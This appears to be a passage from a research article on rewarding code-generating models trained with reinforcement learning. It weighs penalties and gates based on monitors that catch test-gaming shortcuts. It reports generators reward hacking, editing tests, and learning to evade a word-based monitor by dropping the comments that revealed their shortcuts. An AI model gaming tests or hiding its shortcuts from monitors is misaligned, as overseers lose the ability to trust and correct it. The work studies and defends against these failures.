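The low weights fail for a simple reason. At λ = 0.5, HackTrace gave successful shortcuts an average suspicion of 0.88 and failed attempts 0.16. A successful shortcut therefore earned 1 − 0.44 = 0.56, while a failure earned −0.08. To rank a detected shortcut below a failure, the designer needs

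λ > 1 / (ψ of the shortcut − ψ of the failure)

which is about 1.4 here. This resembles the condition on the test weight in a weighted sum, except that here the penalty has to outweigh the reward for passing. It does not explain everything, because HackTrace did worse than the self-report monitor at λ = 0.5 even though it gave shortcuts higher suspicion scores.

A large penalty also increases the harm from false alarms. At λ = 10, on problems with correct tests, honest passing programs lost an average of 1.99 points to false alarms from one self-report monitor in the second half of the 120-step runs, more than the 1 point they earned for passing. When Jiang and colleagues continued ten of these runs to step 360, only 2.2% of attempts were honest passes by the end, and 90% contained no program. With HackTrace, 21.8% were honest passes. A self-report monitor trained on more complete labels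 did not cause this collapse, so the collapse came from the first monitor's errors rather than from self-report monitoring in general.

The generator can also learn to evade the monitor. A penalty based on the words in the finished code worked at first, but by step 240 the generator had largely stopped writing the comments that revealed its shortcuts. Of 344 shortcuts late in training, 339 received a suspicion score below 0.5, and shortcuts again made up 46% of the passing programs. A monitor based on structural features of the code remained effective over the same period.

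A monitor's training examples also affect which shortcuts it catches. Under a hard gate, a shortcut that fails the tests earns the same zero as an honest failure, so the gate doesn't discourage the attempt. Jiang and colleagues found that when the model could edit the tests, monitors trained only on successful shortcuts usually ranked failed shortcuts as less suspicious than honest work. Training the monitors on attempted shortcuts, whether or not they worked, largely fixed this.

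### A second condition for credit

Instead of subtracting a penalty, a designer can require the program to pass the tests and satisfy a monitor:

R = T·C·(w_T + P)

Here C is 1 if the monitor's suspicion score stays below a threshold and 0 otherwise. A detected shortcut then gets no reward, and a legitimate program that is wrongly flagged loses no more than its reward for passing. This makes the gate depend on a proxy score, which helps if the score detects shortcuts that the tests miss, as Damani and colleagues' second network did with programs that had edited their own tests.

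The threshold matters with GRPO because GRPO standardises rewards within each group. If the designer instead multiplies the reward for passing by 1 − ψ, a shortcut with a suspicion of 0.89 still earns 11% of that reward. If the other seven samples in the group fail and earn zero, standardisation gives the shortcut an advantage of +2.65, the same as if it had earned the full reward. With a strict threshold, every reward in the group is zero, so the shortcut's advantage is also zero and training neither encourages nor discourages it. A large enough penalty would make the shortcut less likely.

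Jiang and colleagues subtract the suspicion score and do not test a strict second condition. Their closest variant penalised only suspicion above 0.5. Late in training, 17.1% of attempts with this variant were honest passes, compared with 6.2% with the original self-report penalty, but 5.2% of its passes were shortcuts, compared with 0.6%. A threshold therefore protects honest programs but allows shortcuts that look only mildly suspicious. The evidence for penalties is stronger, but a second condition is easier to justify when false alarms are common or a large penalty might stop the generator from answering.

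### Whether every fixed reward eventually fails

The Qwen Team argues that no fixed reward function can remain effective as the generator becomes more capable, so developers have to keep rebuilding their checks. Its premises are that every check only approximates what the user wants, that training widens the gap between the two, and that stronger generators find loopholes that weaker ones miss.

The first premise holds for most software, but not for every task. For example, a program can check directly that a sorted list contains the same records as the original, in surname order, with ties in their original order. The paper also cites Rice's theorem, which implies that no procedure can decide a nontrivial property of behaviour for every program, but a developer can still check a proof about one particular program. The harder problem is usually that the developer has not specified everything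 the user wants.

Training does not always widen the gap, at least not quickly. Prime Intellect, a company that trains models with reinforcement learning, found that how often a shortcut appears before training often predicts whether it will take over. GRPO can reinforce only what the generator produces. In groups of eight samples, a shortcut that appears once in 100 samples will occur in about 8% of groups, while one that appears once in 10,000 will occur in fewer than 0.1%. This may help explain why EleutherAI's models rarely learned to cheat without prompting.

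The evidence on whether stronger generators cheat more is mixed. In Cursor's results, newer models gained more from leaked answers, but GPT-6.2 Astra cheated least in Gray Swan's tests. Developers may have trained these models specifically not to cheat, so a low cheating rate does not show that an unchanged reward would have been enough.

Experiments with monitors also give only partial support. Jiang and colleagues' word-based monitor failed within 240 steps, but a fixed version of HackTrace still kept shortcuts to 0.8% of passes late in a 360-step run. That run did not test whether HackTrace would withstand a much stronger generator. The Qwen Team compared an updated monitor with no monitor, so its results do not separate the benefit of updating a monitor from the benefit of having one. Training successively stronger generators against a fixed monitor and, separately, against an updated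 one would test the claim directly.

The evidence therefore does not fully support the universal claim, but the advice to keep checking is sound. Developers can sample passing attempts throughout training, inspect how the generator produced them, and run the programs on fresh hidden tests. Passing attempts deserve particular attention because a successful shortcut raises the pass rate just as a real solution does.
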